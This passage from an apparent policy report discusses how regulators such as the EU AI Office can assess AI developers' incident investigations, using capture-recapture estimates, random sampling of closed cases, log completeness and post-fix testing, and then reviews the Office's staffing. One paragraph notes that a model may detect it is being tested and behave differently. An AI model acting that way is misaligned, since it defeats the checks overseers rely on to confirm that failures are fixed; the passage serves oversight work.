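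**The share found by outsiders** can be low because a company's monitors work well or because outsiders have no way to reach it. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems before OpenAI made the connection, which reflects badly on OpenAI's monitoring. Anthropic does better on this measure for its first three intrusions, which it found itself. But at least two of the victims had noticed nothing, so a low share may also mean that the incidents were hard for outsiders to detect.

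The number of reports is not on the checklist because it is ambiguous. A company with few reports may have had few incidents or may have missed most of them. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake, can help resolve this by comparing two separate lists.

Suppose a company's monitors find 40 incidents in a year and outsiders find 10, of which 5 are on both lists. The monitors caught half of the incidents that outsiders found. If they also caught half of all the others, the total is about 80:

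40 × 10 ÷ 5 = 80

The two lists contain 45 different incidents (40 + 10 − 5), so about 35 remain undiscovered. The result is very sensitive to the number of incidents on both lists. With 4, the estimated total would be 100, and with 6 it would be about 67. The method also assumes the two lists are independent. In practice, monitors and outsiders will both tend to find the most conspicuous incidents, which makes the estimate too low. It is still much more informative than the number of reports alone.

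Closed cases look convincing if the company chooses which ones to show, so the regulator should choose them. If 10 per cent of cases were wrongly closed, a random sample of 30 would include none of them only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9^30). If 1 per cent were wrongly closed, it would include none about 74 per cent of the time. Finding no mistakes in 30 cases is therefore good evidence against widespread carelessness but weak evidence against the occasional serious mistake.

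The regulator should measure log completeness for the period and systems involved in the incident. A company that loses 48 hours of logs in a year still has about 99.5 per cent of them, but the incident may have happened during those 48 hours. METR measured completeness this way at OpenAI by checking whether it could match messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them.

Rival explanations for an incident are easy to invent, so an investigator learns more by seriously testing two plausible ones than by listing and rejecting ten implausible ones. The most revealing question to ask an investigator is which result would have changed their mind.

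Independence is hard to judge from an organisation chart, because a risk executive may report directly to the board but never manage to delay a launch. A regulator could ask when that person last reopened a case or overruled a research manager. If that has never happened, either the company's decisions were good or the executive has no real power. The regulator would need to read some closed cases to tell which.

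A verified fix may still fail outside the test. If a company reruns the original task 300 times after a fix and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For an agent that does the task a million times a day, that is up to about 10,000 failures daily. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, or the fix may stop only the exact behaviour that caused the incident. Tests on similar tasks and monitoring after the fix provide stronger evidence.

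Regulators should use these figures to decide what to ask next, not as targets. If a regulator penalises long detection times, companies will stop searching old logs. If it penalises a high share of incidents found by outsiders, companies will make it harder for outsiders to report. The checklist should also vary with severity, since a near miss doesn't justify testing every measure.

A developer has probably investigated well if it finds its own mistakes, reports them early and can show how it searched for others, even if its numbers look bad.

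### Do regulators have enough staff?

Regulators need specialists to check an investigation properly, and the AI Office has fewer than its supporters wanted. When the Code was published in July 2025, the chairs of its safety chapter backed a call for 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 across the team implementing the Act. In a statement published with the chapter, they also called for faster hiring, higher pay for technical experts, and a unit to track frontier AI developments.

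About a year later, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Office's total staff equalled roughly 70 per cent of the target for the team implementing the Act, while the safety unit had only about 40 per cent of its own target. The 70 per cent figure overstates progress towards the target, because the Office also promotes the use of AI and not all its staff work on the Act.

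Later figures are inconsistent. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff in late July, but three days later McNeil reported that the Office was adding 38 people. The two figures may cover different groups. If the 38 were all new and all joined the safety unit, it would have close to 80 people, still well short of 100. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) reports that eight think tanks have since asked for 160 staff by 2030.

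The EU AI Office has struggled to recruit for years. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in 2025 the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn more than $1 million. Recruits had to be EU citizens, and officials felt pressure to balance nationalities. Applications for a lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce its choice, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, until July 2026.

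The best available budget comparison, also from 2025, put the AI Office's funding at €46.5 million, against an initial £100 million for the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but has no law to enforce. The British institute had about 250 staff, roughly 90 of them technical. The comparison shows that a European government can hire technical experts faster when it relaxes its pay and nationality rules, though it doesn't show that the EU needs the same number of staff.

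A small team may be enough because it supervises few companies. If 15 providers owe the systemic-risk duties, a unit of 36 has more than two people for each. But incidents tend to cluster, as they did in the summer of 2026, so the unit may have to handle several at once.

As a rough calculation, suppose a full check of one investigation takes five specialists three months, or 15 person-months, and the unit can spend a third of its time on such checks. With 36 people, it would have 144 person-months a year for them, enough for about nine investigations. With 100 people, it could check about 26. Nine checks a year might be enough for the most serious cases, but the unit would have little time left for random samples of closed cases and near misses, which would show what companies had failed to report.

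The Scientific Panel can add expertise, but it cannot replace permanent staff because most of its members have other jobs. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, argues that the most demanding duties currently depend on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

If the AI Office cannot hire quickly, it should spend its time on checks that companies cannot easily prepare for, such as choosing its own sample of closed cases and comparing a company's logs with a victim's. It would learn more about how a company investigates by reading a few cases closely than by collecting a long report on every one. The American offices could learn something the same way, but they would first need the power to ask for the files.
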